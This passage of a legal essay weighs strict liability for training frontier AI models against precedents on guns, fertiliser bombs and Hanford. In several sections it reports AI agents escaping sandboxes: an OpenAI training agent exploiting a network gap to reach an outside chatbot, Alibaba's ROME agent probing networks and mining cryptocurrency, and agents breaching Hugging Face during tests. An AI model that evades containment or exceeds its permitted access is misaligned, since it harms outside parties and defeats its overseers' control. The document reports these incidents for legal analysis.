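The court then decided that the gun was not a defective product, because it had fired a bullet as its maker intended. But Eldridge went on to describe guns known as "Saturday Night Specials", which were small, cheap, badly made and easy to conceal. They were too inaccurate and unreliable for police work, sport or self-defence, so their main use was in crime, and their manufacturers knew or should have known this. He quoted a magazine report in which a salesman for Rohm's American subsidiary said he would be afraid to fire one of the company's guns. The court held that anyone who made or sold such a gun was strictly liable when a criminal shot an innocent person with it.

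So there is a precedent for holding a manufacturer strictly liable for a stranger's crime, but it would not help much against the developer of a general-purpose AI model. The Maryland judges refused to extend the liability to handguns in general because state law recognised that people had legitimate uses for them, and a frontier model has far more legitimate uses than a revolver. The ruling would fit better if a company trained a model to write ransomware and marketed it to criminals. The judges also warned that a short barrel alone did not make a gun a Saturday Night Special. A trial judge had to look for other signs, such as poor materials or a low price. Courts that took the same approach to AI would hesitate to impose liability based on a single measurement like training compute.

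In October 1985 The Christian Science Monitor predicted that the push to repeal the ruling would come from Maryland's legislature. In 1988 the legislature ended gun makers' strict liability for criminals' use of their guns. The same law replaced claims for damages after a shooting with a check before sale, by setting up a board to decide which handguns dealers could sell in the state.

### Fertiliser bombs

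On 26 February 1993 terrorists set off a bomb, allegedly made from ordinary fertiliser, in the car park under the World Trade Center in New York and killed six people. The Port Authority, which owned the building, sued three fertiliser manufacturers. It claimed that the companies had been negligent, that the fertiliser was a defective product, and that they should have told dealers to check what buyers wanted it for. It did not claim that making fertiliser was an abnormally dangerous activity, so the case is not a ruling on that subject. The case is still relevant because anyone who sues under strict liability must also prove proximate cause.

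The Port Authority had a good argument that the danger was known and avoidable. An accidental explosion of ammonium nitrate had killed 468 people at Texas City about half a century before. Protesters had bombed a building at the University of Wisconsin with the same substance, and several European governments had restricted it. In 1968 an inventor had patented a way to stop ammonium nitrate fertiliser from detonating, by mixing in five to ten per cent of another fertiliser at little extra cost. The patent had lapsed in 1985, so anyone could use the method for free.

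Bassler (1997) dismissed the Port Authority's claims against the fertiliser manufacturers before trial in *Port Authority of NY and NJ v. Arcadian Corp*, and the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Port Auths. of NY & NJ v. Arcadian Corp* (1999). The judges assumed that the Port Authority's allegations were true but still found that the manufacturers owed it no duty, because fertiliser does not explode until someone mixes it with other things and the companies had no control over it after selling it. On proximate cause, they held that the terrorists' crime broke the causal link between the fertiliser and the damage, and that a few incidents scattered over decades had made such a bombing no more than "a remote or theoretical possibility".

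The Third Circuit found support in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), which arose from the Oklahoma City bombing. The Tenth Circuit, another federal appeal court, held that the bombing was unforeseeable and that the bombers' crime was a supervening cause of the plaintiffs' injuries. In the passage that the Third Circuit quoted, the Tenth Circuit rejected a negligence claim, so this passage too is evidence about causation and not about which activities are abnormally dangerous.

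The comparison with AI is closest when a developer publishes a model's weights and someone else strips out the safeguards. Like the fertiliser, the model then does harm only after a criminal has altered it, beyond the manufacturer's control. The comparison is weaker when a customer asks a model on the developer's servers for a working cyberattack and gets one, because the customer has altered nothing and the developer could have refused.

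Misuse of AI is also easier to foresee than the judges thought the bombing was in 1993, and AI companies publicly warn of it. But the Third Circuit held that under New Jersey law a manufacturer's own knowledge of earlier incidents was not enough, and that the danger had to be one the industry could reasonably have anticipated. Under New York law, a manufacturer might not be liable even if the industry had anticipated the danger. On that point the judges relied on a case in which a criminal had put cyanide in Tylenol capsules. The manufacturer had no duty to design its product to prevent this, although someone had done the same thing four years earlier.

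The Alaska court was much stricter with the companies whose magazine the thieves blew up, and six earlier break-ins were enough to make that explosion foreseeable. This may be partly because those break-ins had happened at the defendants' own sites, while the earlier fertiliser bombs had no particular connection to the three manufacturers. A developer whose customers had repeatedly used its models for attacks would be in a worse position than the fertiliser companies.

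### The words "by all actors"

The Third Restatement makes it harder still to base strict liability on misuse. Factor (c) of the Second Restatement does not specify whose care is supposed to remove the risk, so Burkett's lawyers could argue that no amount of care by a gun maker would stop criminals from shooting people. Section 20 of the Third, which Open Casebook also reprints, specifies reasonable care "by all actors".

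To apply those words, a court must assume that everyone involved behaves reasonably and then consider how much danger is left. Blasting would still crack the neighbours' walls, but a tank car of acrylonitrile would hardly ever leak, and nobody would use a handgun to rob a grocery store or fertiliser to blow up an office building. On this reading, attacks with an AI model do not count towards the risk either, however likely they are in practice.

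A plaintiff could argue that "all actors" covers only people who take part in the activity, such as the shipper, the carrier and the railyard in *Indiana Harbor Belt*, and not criminals who exploit it. The danger of crime would then count in deciding whether the activity is abnormally dangerous. The wording of section 20 does not rule out this reading, but it would help victims who sue gun makers as much as it would help victims of AI misuse. Courts have almost always refused to treat the sale of guns as abnormally dangerous, so a judge would want a good reason to adopt a reading that reopened that question.

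The words may also limit which victims can recover if training qualifies for some other reason. Suppose a court decided that training was abnormally dangerous because models might escape and do damage on their own. Section 29 would limit strict liability to harm from that risk, and that liability would not extend to a family whose relative died in a criminal's cyberattack on a hospital. Unlike the victims of an escaped model, the family would probably have to prove negligence.

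### When nobody misuses the model

Unlike handguns and fertiliser, an AI model with access to tools can act on its own. If it damages someone's computers while carrying out a task its user set in good faith, there may be no misuser to blame. The danger would then remain even when everyone took reasonable care, so the words "by all actors" would not rule out strict liability. A developer might argue that the model itself is an actor that failed to take care, but this seems unlikely to work because the law does not treat a model as a person who can owe anyone a duty.

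This reply also deals with part of Posner's reasoning. He could blame the leak on carelessness because acrylonitrile does not corrode sound valves. A model that escaped from a competently built test environment would be more like an acid that does corrode them. The OpenAI model that escaped in July 2026 might be an example, but only if its environment was competently built. If ordinary precautions would have contained the model, its victim has a negligence claim and, on Posner's view, does not need strict liability.

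The reply, however, does not help victims of deliberate misuse, and the harm they suffer is much of the reason for strict liability. It also requires proof that the danger from models acting on their own is "highly significant" even when developers are careful, and a handful of incidents would not establish how often models cause harm despite that care. Section 20 covers only physical harm, so it would probably exclude the losses if a model emptied people's bank accounts.

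Even where the reply succeeds, it may not show that training is the dangerous activity. When a model harms someone while a customer is using it, the harm comes from running the model, perhaps on the developer's servers. A court could hold the developer responsible for supplying a defective product, or for running a dangerous system, without ruling on how the model was trained. Making the model would be harder to separate from using it if the harm happened during training.

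## Harm during the run itself: OpenAI's September 2026 incident and plutonium production at Hanford

A model can cause harm during training, before anyone uses it. This is less likely in pretraining, when the model only predicts text, than in reinforcement learning. Developers now train many models as agents, which carry out tasks by running code and using other software, and an agent in training may reach computers outside the company. If the agent damages one of them, the developer can't argue that it had already released the product.

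### The run that OpenAI stopped

On 20 September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's internet restrictions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes at length from OpenAI's report on the incident. The agent's task was to find information about someone who had published a blog post. It searched a stored copy of the web, and when it didn't find the answer there, it tried to reach the live internet. After its first attempts failed, it found a gap in the network controls and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. A test question about the capital of France got a reply, so the agent sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four asked how to get further access to the web.

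The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and there was confusion about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. It also decided not to resume training this model.

The published accounts describe no injury, damage or theft, and Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) rates the incident less severe than earlier ones. It is hard to see what loss the chatbot's owner could have sued for.

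OpenAI said its scoring rule had already penalised what the agent did. But in reinforcement learning the penalty comes after the attempt, so it makes a repeat less likely but can't undo what happened. If an attempt damages a stranger's computer, the stranger suffers the loss even though the scoring worked as intended.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its training environments. It had already reduced the number of outside connections after an incident in July, but the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that remained connected, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, with no internet access for its most advanced models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security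 concerns*, the company said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit or easier to detect.

### Alibaba's ROME agent

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by Alibaba researchers about a model called ROME, had reported more alarming behaviour. A firewall flagged security violations coming from the team's training servers. The researchers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred across several runs, and their timing matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. Without being instructed to, the agent had tried to reach other machines on the internal network, opened a connection to an outside address, and used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

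The paper lists the harms as diverted computing power, higher bills, and legal and reputational exposure. All of these fell on the developer, so a strict liability rule would not compensate them, because it covers only harm to other people. ROME does show that reinforcement learning can produce harmful actions that nobody requested, though the evidence is the developer's own account and includes no figure for how often they occurred.

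### The July attack came from a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models. This was much more serious than the September incident, but it happened during an evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to complete cybersecurity tests. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. The agents were working without the usual safeguards because OpenAI had expected a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, to contain them. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, investigated with a scientist from the AI safety group Redwood Research and described a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

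The attack is therefore evidence about the dangers of testing, although testing and training have a lot in common. In both, an agent receives a task, acts and gets a score, but the program adjusts the weights only in training. OpenAI uses sandboxes for both, and in its technical report on the attack it calls reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend) "a common problem in training and evaluations". Its timeline of the July attack also includes an event in a training run in May. The outside investigators did not examine the earlier training incidents, which Redwood Research lists as out of scope.

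Axios also reports that OpenAI found evidence that its training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack. Hugging Face could use this to argue that training caused its losses. But the harm came later, when OpenAI chose to run the model in a test, so this would be much like arguing that training caused an attack by a customer.

Later that month, Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School used the breaches to argue for strict liability in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026). He suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly and severally liable for harm from "testing or using" it, so the victim could collect the full amount from either. He mentions training only as one reason models have become better at hacking. A company that trained a model and gave away the weights would owe nothing under his rule unless it also hosted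 or used the model.

Porcaro's rule might still cover an incident like the one in September. A court could reasonably find that OpenAI was using the agent, since it was running the agent on computers it controlled. If so, victims of harm during a training run could recover damages without any ruling that training is abnormally dangerous. Porcaro admits that the doctrine has traditionally dealt with injuries and property damage, not financial loss and stolen data. He thinks courts may extend it, especially where a cyberattack also threatens physical harm.

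### Plutonium production at Hanford

American courts have held that a production process can be abnormally dangerous if it releases something harmful. During the Second World War, the federal government built the Hanford plant in Washington State to produce plutonium for atomic bombs. DuPont at first refused to run the plant, then agreed to do so for a payment of one dollar. General Electric took over in September 1946. The process released radioactive iodine, which settled on nearby farmland. Cows ate the contaminated plants, and people who drank the milk absorbed the iodine in their thyroid glands. A later government study estimated that 88 per cent of the plant's iodine emissions occurred between 1944 and 1946.

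The operators could have reduced the emissions by letting the uranium cool for longer, but that would have slowed production. General Electric asked for permission to extend the cooling time, and the Atomic Energy Commission refused.

In 1990 the public first learned how much iodine had escaped. More than two thousand residents sued the companies that had run the plant, blaming the iodine for cancers and other diseases. Under federal law, a federal court heard the case but had to apply Washington's liability rules, which follow the Second Restatement.

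In the 2004 decision *In Re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation*, trial judge William Fremming Nielsen held that the companies were strictly liable, even if they had taken all reasonable care. He defined the dangerous activity narrowly, as the chemical separation needed to produce plutonium, and identified the people at risk as those living downwind.

The Ninth Circuit agreed in *In re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation* (2008). It found that the risk was high and the harm likely to be serious, that some iodine would escape however careful the operators were, and that making plutonium was not a matter of common usage. The judges accepted that the nation had valued the bomb highly and that there was no very appropriate place to make plutonium, but they thought the other factors outweighed these points. A developer sued in a state that follows the Second Restatement could likewise lose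 even if the judge agreed that its models were valuable and that moving the data centre would not help.

Before the Hanford ruling, a federal court in Ohio had also held that operating a nuclear weapons plant was abnormally dangerous, according to ELR's *Crawford v. National Lead Co* (1989). Goetz notes in *Federal Contractor Liability* that the Supreme Court declined to review the Hanford decision. But both cases involved radioactive material, and a judge might be reluctant to compare it with software.

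### The companies' defences

The companies first claimed immunity as government contractors, who can sometimes share the government's own protection from lawsuits if they follow the specifications in a federal contract. The Ninth Circuit rejected the defence because Congress had created a separate compensation scheme for nuclear accidents, under which the government would reimburse the companies. That reason does not apply to AI, so a developer that trained a model to military specifications could still try the defence.

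The companies also argued that their emissions had stayed within authorised limits. The court accepted that a state cannot impose strict liability for releases that federal rules permit, but no such rules had existed in the 1940s. The project's scientists had set "tolerance doses" for the site, which the court treated as internal guidelines without the force of law. OpenAI's safety case, which assumed that the agent could not reach the live internet, was also an internal document. A developer would have a better argument if Congress set binding safety limits for training runs and the developer met them. Even then, its argument would be weaker than a nuclear operator's unless federal law took over AI safety as completely as it has nuclear safety.

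The "public duty" defence came closest to succeeding, and the judges called it a close question. It protects companies that the law requires to do something dangerous, such as a railway that must accept hazardous freight. DuPont had acted out of patriotism, but it had been free to refuse. A developer that trained a model because officials urged it to stay ahead of a rival country would also have been free to refuse.

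Finally, the companies said they had not known in the 1940s how harmful radioactive iodine was. The court held that liability did not require them to have foreseen the particular injury, as long as it fell within a general field of danger they should have anticipated. Under that rule, a developer that knew agents might escape could not avoid liability by showing that nobody had predicted the exact route.

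### What the Hanford ruling could cover

The companies were strictly liable for what escaped while they were making plutonium at Hanford. The lawsuit did not concern the people killed at Nagasaki by the bomb that Hanford helped make.

If an agent in a training run got into a water company's control system and flooded a street, the Hanford decision would support making the developer pay even if it had been careful, because the harm came from the run itself. The decision would be little help to the residents if a stranger used the finished model to flood the same street two years later.

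The injury would not have to appear before the run ended. One Hanford plaintiff, Gloria Wise, learned in 1993 that she had thyroid cancer, decades after the worst emissions. So if an agent copied itself to an outside computer during training and damaged a hospital's equipment months later, a court could treat the copy as something the run had released.

Section 519(2) of the Second Restatement limits strict liability to the "kind of harm" whose risk makes the activity abnormally dangerous. A victim of later misuse could argue that a flooded street is the same kind of harm whoever causes it. But a court worried only about escaping agents would probably treat a criminal's attack as a different risk, as it would under section 29 of the Third Restatement.

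Judge Nielsen's narrow description of the activity, like the one in the Maryland petrol case, would help a plaintiff, who could describe the activity here as reinforcement learning in which an agent has tools and a network connection. That description would probably exclude a run completely cut off from outside networks.

Even under strict liability, the Hanford plaintiffs had to prove that their diseases would not have occurred without Hanford's radiation. The court held a trial for six of them. The first jury found for two, awarding $227,508 to Steve Stanton and $317,251 to Wise. It found against three others, for whom the Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial because of evidentiary errors. The sixth lost before a second jury.

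Victims of a training run could have similar trouble, since the developer would hold many of the records of what its agents did. The victims might not even know whom to sue. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Whether the risk is "highly significant"

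The training incidents at OpenAI and Alibaba do not establish the "highly significant" risk of physical harm that the Third Restatement requires. Neither company has reported that an agent in training injured anyone or damaged an outsider's property. Iodine escaped at Hanford as a normal part of production, whereas an agent's escape is an accident. Nobody has published the proportion of training runs in which such accidents happen. The figure of 100 organisations is of little help because it does not separate training from testing and other uses.

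The September incident also looks preventable. OpenAI has since added two independent layers of protection, either of which would have blocked the agent's access. Staff could also have stopped the run sooner. The chatbot's owner might have had a good negligence claim if it had suffered a loss, and Posner's reasoning about the leaking tank car would then count against strict liability.

Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI's own agents found many weaknesses after the company had tightened its security. METR and Redwood Research found others in a separate review. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs. The Hugging Face attack shows that escaped agents can do real damage to another company's security, though Porcaro calls the known data losses "fairly benign". A court could also consider how bad a future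 escape might be, but it would be relying mostly on forecasts.

Training without internet access may remove much of the danger, but OpenAI said in August that meeting stricter security standards in its research environments had brought "great cost and delays". A developer deciding whether to keep its agents online to save time would face a choice like the one over cooling times at Hanford. Strict liability would give it a reason to disconnect them even if a court might consider it reasonable to keep them online.

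## Weil's proposal to treat training as abnormally dangerous, and Ramakrishnan's objections

Law professor Gabriel Weil, who compared frontier AI to dynamite and a pet tiger, has made the fullest academic case for strict liability. He thinks negligence law rarely covers a company's decision to train a dangerous model, because courts mostly consider how carefully the company trained it. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School thinks Weil is wrong about negligence. He also warns that strict liability would suppress useful products and give a company less reason to be careful when the possible damage exceeds its assets.

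### Weil's argument

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that training and deploying a frontier model puts other people at risk, for instance by helping terrorists build a biological weapon, and that the developer does not bear that risk. Economists call this a negative externality, and their usual remedy is to make whoever causes it pay. A tax suits carbon dioxide because the damage from an extra ton is fairly easy to estimate, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. Weil thinks the risk added by one AI company's decision is hard to estimate in advance, but that when a model does harm, people can often trace it to the company responsible. He would therefore make the company pay after the harm occurs.

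Negligence law already makes some companies pay after they cause harm, but a victim normally has to identify a precaution that the company should have taken. Ramakrishnan quotes Weil's July 2026 manuscript, "Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms", which argues that this may be impossible because some failures will come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". If no known precaution would have helped, then in Weil's view the company was not negligent, and the victim gets nothing even if training the model was a bad idea.

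Weil adds that negligence law only pushes developers to adopt established safety practices. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe, so he wants developers to look for new methods. Strict liability would give them a reason to look, because they would have to pay for all the harm they cause. He also thinks it is easier for courts, because they would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a technical field.

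Weil first made his legal argument in a January 2024 paper, "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence", since retitled "Closing the AI Accountability Gap". The paper applies the Third Restatement's test for abnormally dangerous activities. Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models is clearly not in common usage, because it takes so much computing power. The result then depends on whether a highly significant risk remains even when reasonable care is exercised "by all actors". Weil thinks it does, both from misuse and from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The misalignment argument is easier to defend, because a court may read "by all actors" as excluding the danger from criminals.

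Weil concedes that judges who applied existing doctrine mechanically would probably not reach his conclusion, and that calling any software project abnormally dangerous would be a big step. He thinks judges should take that step if the evidence persuades them that advanced AI could cause human extinction. But he would prefer legislatures to act first, because companies change their behaviour when they expect to be held liable, and court decisions may come too late to create that expectation.

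### Henson's argument from unpredictability

Renee Henson also thinks negligence law would leave victims without a remedy, but for a different reason. She stresses the "black box" problem, that even the people who build an AI system may be unable to explain or predict what it does. Negligence law makes people answer for harm they should have foreseen, so a system's maker may escape liability if nobody could have foreseen what the system would do. Henson compares AI with nuclear energy, whose creators also knew it could do enormous harm but didn't fully understand how.

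Her argument creates a difficulty, because the Third Restatement requires a "foreseeable" risk for strict liability too. Henson herself accepts that there is little reason to impose strict liability on someone who could not have known that their conduct was harmful. The best answer is that a developer can foresee that a powerful model may do serious damage without foreseeing what the damage will be. The Ninth Circuit required no more than that of the companies at Hanford.

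Henson tests her view on the program that favoured White patients for extra medical care. She thinks three of the six factors in the Second Restatement favour strict liability: a high risk, serious harm, and a danger that reasonable care cannot remove. The program had used patients' past costs to estimate their needs, and Black patients had historically spent less on health care. The bias fell by 84 per cent when the researchers who found it worked with the manufacturer to include patients' health in the prediction, so her evidence for the third factor is weaker than it looks.

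Henson treats the remaining 16 per cent of the bias as unavoidable. She takes 16 per cent of 24.8 million to estimate, very roughly, that it could harm almost four million Black patients. But the fact that 16 per cent of the original bias remains does not mean that 16 per cent of patients are harmed. A court might also give more weight to the 84 per cent that one change removed. Posner sent the leaking tank car case back to negligence law because ordinary care would have prevented the leak.

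### Training, or training and deployment

Neither Henson nor Weil gives much reason to single out training. Henson thinks the danger arises in the hospital, when a doctor relies on the program. Weil usually names training and deployment together, as he did in the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). In his magazine essay, he writes of the "development" of frontier AI, which could mean training, deployment or both.

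Weil's economic argument works whether strict liability attaches to training or to deployment. A company that trains a model, sells access to it and has to pay for the harm has the same reason to be careful either way. The wording matters when a developer trains a model but doesn't deploy it. If liability required both steps, the rule would not cover a developer whose weights were stolen before release, or one that left deployment to another company. Weil probably does not want to exclude the developer whose weights were stolen, since he discusses developers' liability for harm that follows a cybersecurity breach.

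His point about common usage does favour applying strict liability to training rather than deployment. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but anyone with suitable computers can deploy one whose weights are public, and millions of people use AI models every day. A lawyer relying on the Third Restatement could therefore more easily show that training is uncommon than that deployment is.

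The unpredictability that worries Weil also originates in training, when a model acquires abilities that nobody planned. But those abilities can't harm outsiders until the model can act or somebody can use it. That can happen during training, as it did when OpenAI's agent got past the company's internet restrictions, but most of the expected harm comes later. A legislature could therefore accept all of Weil's points about externalities and unpredictable behaviour and still attach liability to release rather than to training.

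### Choosing the size of a run

The better argument for looking at training is about the activity level. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier, which puts more pedestrians at risk. Few judges would let a jury find that choice negligent, but a strictly liable driver would have to weigh the view against the extra damage.

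A developer makes a similar choice when it decides how large a training run to do. Suppose it can choose among three sizes and will take every reasonable precaution whichever it picks. The amounts in the table are invented. Expected harm is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability, so $1 billion of expected harm could be a one per cent chance of a $100 billion loss.

| Size of run (operations) | Profit before damages | Expected harm to others | Profit minus expected harm |
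|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $1.0 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 10^26 | $1.6 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 10^27 | $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |

If courts look only at precautions, the careful developer pays nothing under negligence law and chooses the largest run, which earns it $2 billion. Under strict liability, it expects to pay for the harm as well, so it chooses the middle run. If nobody else gains or loses anything, the middle run is also best for society, because going from 10^26 to 10^27 operations adds $0.4 billion of profit and $0.7 billion of expected harm.

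This is Shavell's argument for strict liability in general. To reach the same result through negligence law, a court would have to work out how much driving, blasting or training was worthwhile, and he doubts that courts can do this. Under strict liability, the court only has to decide who caused the harm and how large it was. The developer weighs the profits against the risks, and it usually knows more about both than the court does.

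However, the developer may not know enough to judge the expected harm accurately. A truck driver's insurer has decades of accident records, but before a run starts, the developer can only estimate what the model will be able to do. If the developer estimates the expected harm from the largest run at $0.2 billion when it is really $1 billion, it will choose that run under either kind of liability.

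### Whether negligence law covers the decision to train

Ramakrishnan disputes that negligence law ignores such choices. Lawyers can describe many risky decisions as either too much of an activity or too little care, and he finds it more natural to treat developing or releasing a dangerous model as a lack of care. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a cricket ball hit out of the ground, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket at a ground where they cannot avoid creating a substantial risk to others. On this approach, a jury could find a developer negligent for the largest run in the table because the run's extra harm exceeded its extra profit.

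Ramakrishnan also doubts that developers would use the defence Weil fears, that nobody could have predicted or prevented the model's behaviour. A company that argued this to a jury would be admitting that it had released the model anyway, and the jury might award punitive damages on top of compensation. He found no case in which an AI developer had tried this defence. When the estate of Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that a chatbot had encouraged the teenager to kill himself, the company replied that it had tested the chatbot thoroughly.

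These examples show that negligence law can reach a decision to sell or release something, but they are much weaker evidence that it can reach a decision to train. Wyeth had sold its drug, and OpenAI had released its chatbot. If a model escaped during a training run, or thieves took it from storage, the developer would not have released anything, though the victim could still accuse it of poor containment or security. If both had been reasonable, the victim would need a jury to find that the company should not have trained the model, or should have trained a smaller one.

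Ramakrishnan acknowledges that judges sometimes dismiss claims of this sort before a jury can consider them, because they doubt their own competence or defer to social norms or to other branches of government. The Third Restatement mentions such a ruling on claims that merely manufacturing a product was negligent. He expects judges to defer less on AI, because people accept scenic drives but not the release of a system that may do serious harm. It is hard to know whether judges would feel the same way about training a model inside a data centre.

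Carelessness is also hard to prove, because the developer has most of the evidence. Ramakrishnan's answer is what he calls a malfunction doctrine. If a model did something clearly wrong, such as stealing a stranger's property, that alone would entitle the victim to put the case to a jury. Under a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful. This would remove much of the practical advantage of strict liability for people harmed by a malfunctioning model, but it would do little for someone whose attacker had used a model that worked as the attacker wanted.

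Even with this change, a careful developer could win a negligence case and would have less reason to look for new safety methods. Weil points out that Ramakrishnan and his two co-authors conceded in 2024 that only strict liability encourages that search. They disagreed with Weil mainly about regulation. In Lawfare, they gave tort law a "subsidiary" role and said that, if forced to choose, society should probably prefer administrative regulation.

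### Benefits the developer does not capture

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its models do while receiving only part of the benefit. A researcher who finds a new treatment with a model's help pays the developer for access, not for the lives saved. Many people use general-purpose models for many purposes, so he expects these uncaptured benefits to be especially large.

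Suppose the three runs in the earlier example also bring other people benefits worth $0.2 billion, $0.5 billion and $1.5 billion, for which the developer cannot charge. The total gain to society is then $1.1 billion from the smallest run, $1.8 billion from the middle one and $2.5 billion from the largest. The largest run is now best for society, but under strict liability the developer would still choose the middle one, because it would pay for the extra harm and receive none of the extra benefit to others. Under negligence law it would be free to choose the largest.

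Weil has two replies. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he argues that developers and their customers largely capture the benefits of more capable AI, while other people bear most of the risk. This only partly answers the objection. If a customer pays $20 for $1,000 of value from a model, the other $980 does not affect which training run the developer chooses.

He also proposes, as Shavell does, that governments subsidise AI development that benefits other people. Weil notes that Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies, so exempting developers from paying for harm would add a second, poorly targeted subsidy. In the example, a subsidy equal to the benefits to other people would lead the developer to choose the largest run even under strict liability.

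Ramakrishnan thinks no government could work out the right amounts for a technology with so many unpredictable uses. He also argues that a general subsidy would not affect how a model treats individual requests. If a developer must pay whenever a user asks for the safe dose of a common medicine and then harms himself using the answer, it has a reason to make the model refuse, and a large research grant does not change that. Only a payment for each useful answer would change it, and he doubts that any legislature would or should set one up.

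This is a good reason to worry about strict liability for what a model tells its users. It is a weaker reason to oppose strict liability for choosing a larger run, since a government could at least tie a subsidy to that choice. It is weakest against strict liability for harm done during the run, because the public gains nothing when an agent in training damages a stranger's computer. Keeping agents online saves time, which mainly benefits the developer, though the public may get a better model sooner.

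Some defenders of strict liability accept that costly activities should shrink. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English court said that if a dangerous machine did not earn enough to pay for the damage it caused, it was "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". Ramakrishnan responds that fear of lawsuits has probably driven some very useful vaccines off the market or reduced their production.

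He also gives examples in which almost any court would refuse to hold the developer liable. In one, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a digital wallet and steal its contents. In another, a university carelessly adapts a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. The developer could not foresee most of the ways other people might misuse or alter a general-purpose model, and might be unable to insure against them.

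Weil's proposal is narrower than the rule both examples are aimed at, which would make developers pay for every misuse. If a court called training abnormally dangerous because a model might design a new virus or escape, then under section 29 of the Third Restatement the owner of the digital wallet and the patient would have to rely on other claims.

Ramakrishnan considers a rule limited to dangerous abilities but finds the line hard to draw. Designing a new pathogen would plainly count as dangerous, while sending emails efficiently would not. Attacking a power grid autonomously also seems dangerous enough. The answer is less clear for a model that can find flaws in complicated software, or only in simple software. He thinks a court could decide these cases only by asking how much risk each ability adds and how good the reasons are for releasing the model, which courts already ask in negligence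 cases. He also notes that courts, in the gun cases and elsewhere, have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous things strictly liable.

The balance can also change once many attackers have models that are good at hacking, because publishing another might then help defenders more than it helps attackers. A jury in a negligence case could take this into account, but under strict liability the developer would have to pay the victims of attacks that used its model even if the release had prevented many more attacks.

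### Whether training will become common

To support his view that training may stop being uncommon, Ramakrishnan cites a prediction by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In April 2026 Clark said that within a year and a half, openly available Chinese models would have the hacking abilities of Anthropic's then-newest model.

That prediction is mostly about use, however. If a million people download a model published by a Chinese company, they can all use it, but only one company has trained it. The comments to the Second Restatement, which Henson quotes, describe an activity as common if "the great mass of mankind" or many people in the community customarily carry it on. Training frontier models would hardly meet that description even if a hundred companies did it.

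Henson also replies that the law tolerates familiar risks because the public has come to accept them, and that people can't accept a risk they don't know about. In a survey she cites, only 30 per cent of Americans recognised all six examples of AI in everyday life. She is writing about undisclosed AI in products, but most people probably know even less about training runs. However, her reply would also apply to almost any industrial process, since few people could say how factories make acrylonitrile.

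### Damages larger than the company

Ramakrishnan's last objection concerns disasters large enough to bankrupt the developer. He imagines a company with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a one per cent risk of disaster, but the disaster would do $1 trillion of damage with one release and $5 trillion with the other, and the more dangerous release is more profitable. Under strict liability, the company would lose all its assets in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence law, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the company had been careful, which would let it keep its assets.

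In a footnote he gives a more detailed example. A developer with assets of $5 billion faces a two per cent risk of causing $200 billion of harm. A basic safety regime costing $10 million would cut the risk to one per cent, an advanced one costing $50 million would cut it to 0.5 per cent, and a comprehensive one costing $200 million would cut it to 0.1 per cent. He does not work out what each step is worth. Moving from the basic to the advanced regime, for instance, costs another $40 million and lowers the risk by half a percentage point. That reduction is worth $1 billion to society (0.5 per cent of $200 billion) but only $25 million to the developer (0.5 per cent of its $5 billion in assets).

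The table gives the gain from each step under strict liability, minus the step's extra cost. The last column repeats the calculation for a developer from which a court could collect $100 billion.

| Step | Extra cost | Net gain to society | Net gain to developer with $5 billion | Net gain to developer with $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From no regime to basic | $10 million | $1,990 million | $40 million | $990 million |
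| From basic to advanced | $40 million | $960 million | −$15 million | $460 million |
| From advanced to comprehensive | $150 million | $650 million | −$130 million | $250 million |

Society gains from every step, but the smaller developer stops at the basic regime. Under strict liability, the developer has some reason to be careful, because making a disaster less likely also reduces the chance that it goes bankrupt. But it has too little reason to reduce the risk further, and no reason to limit the damage from a disaster unless it could bring that damage below $5 billion.

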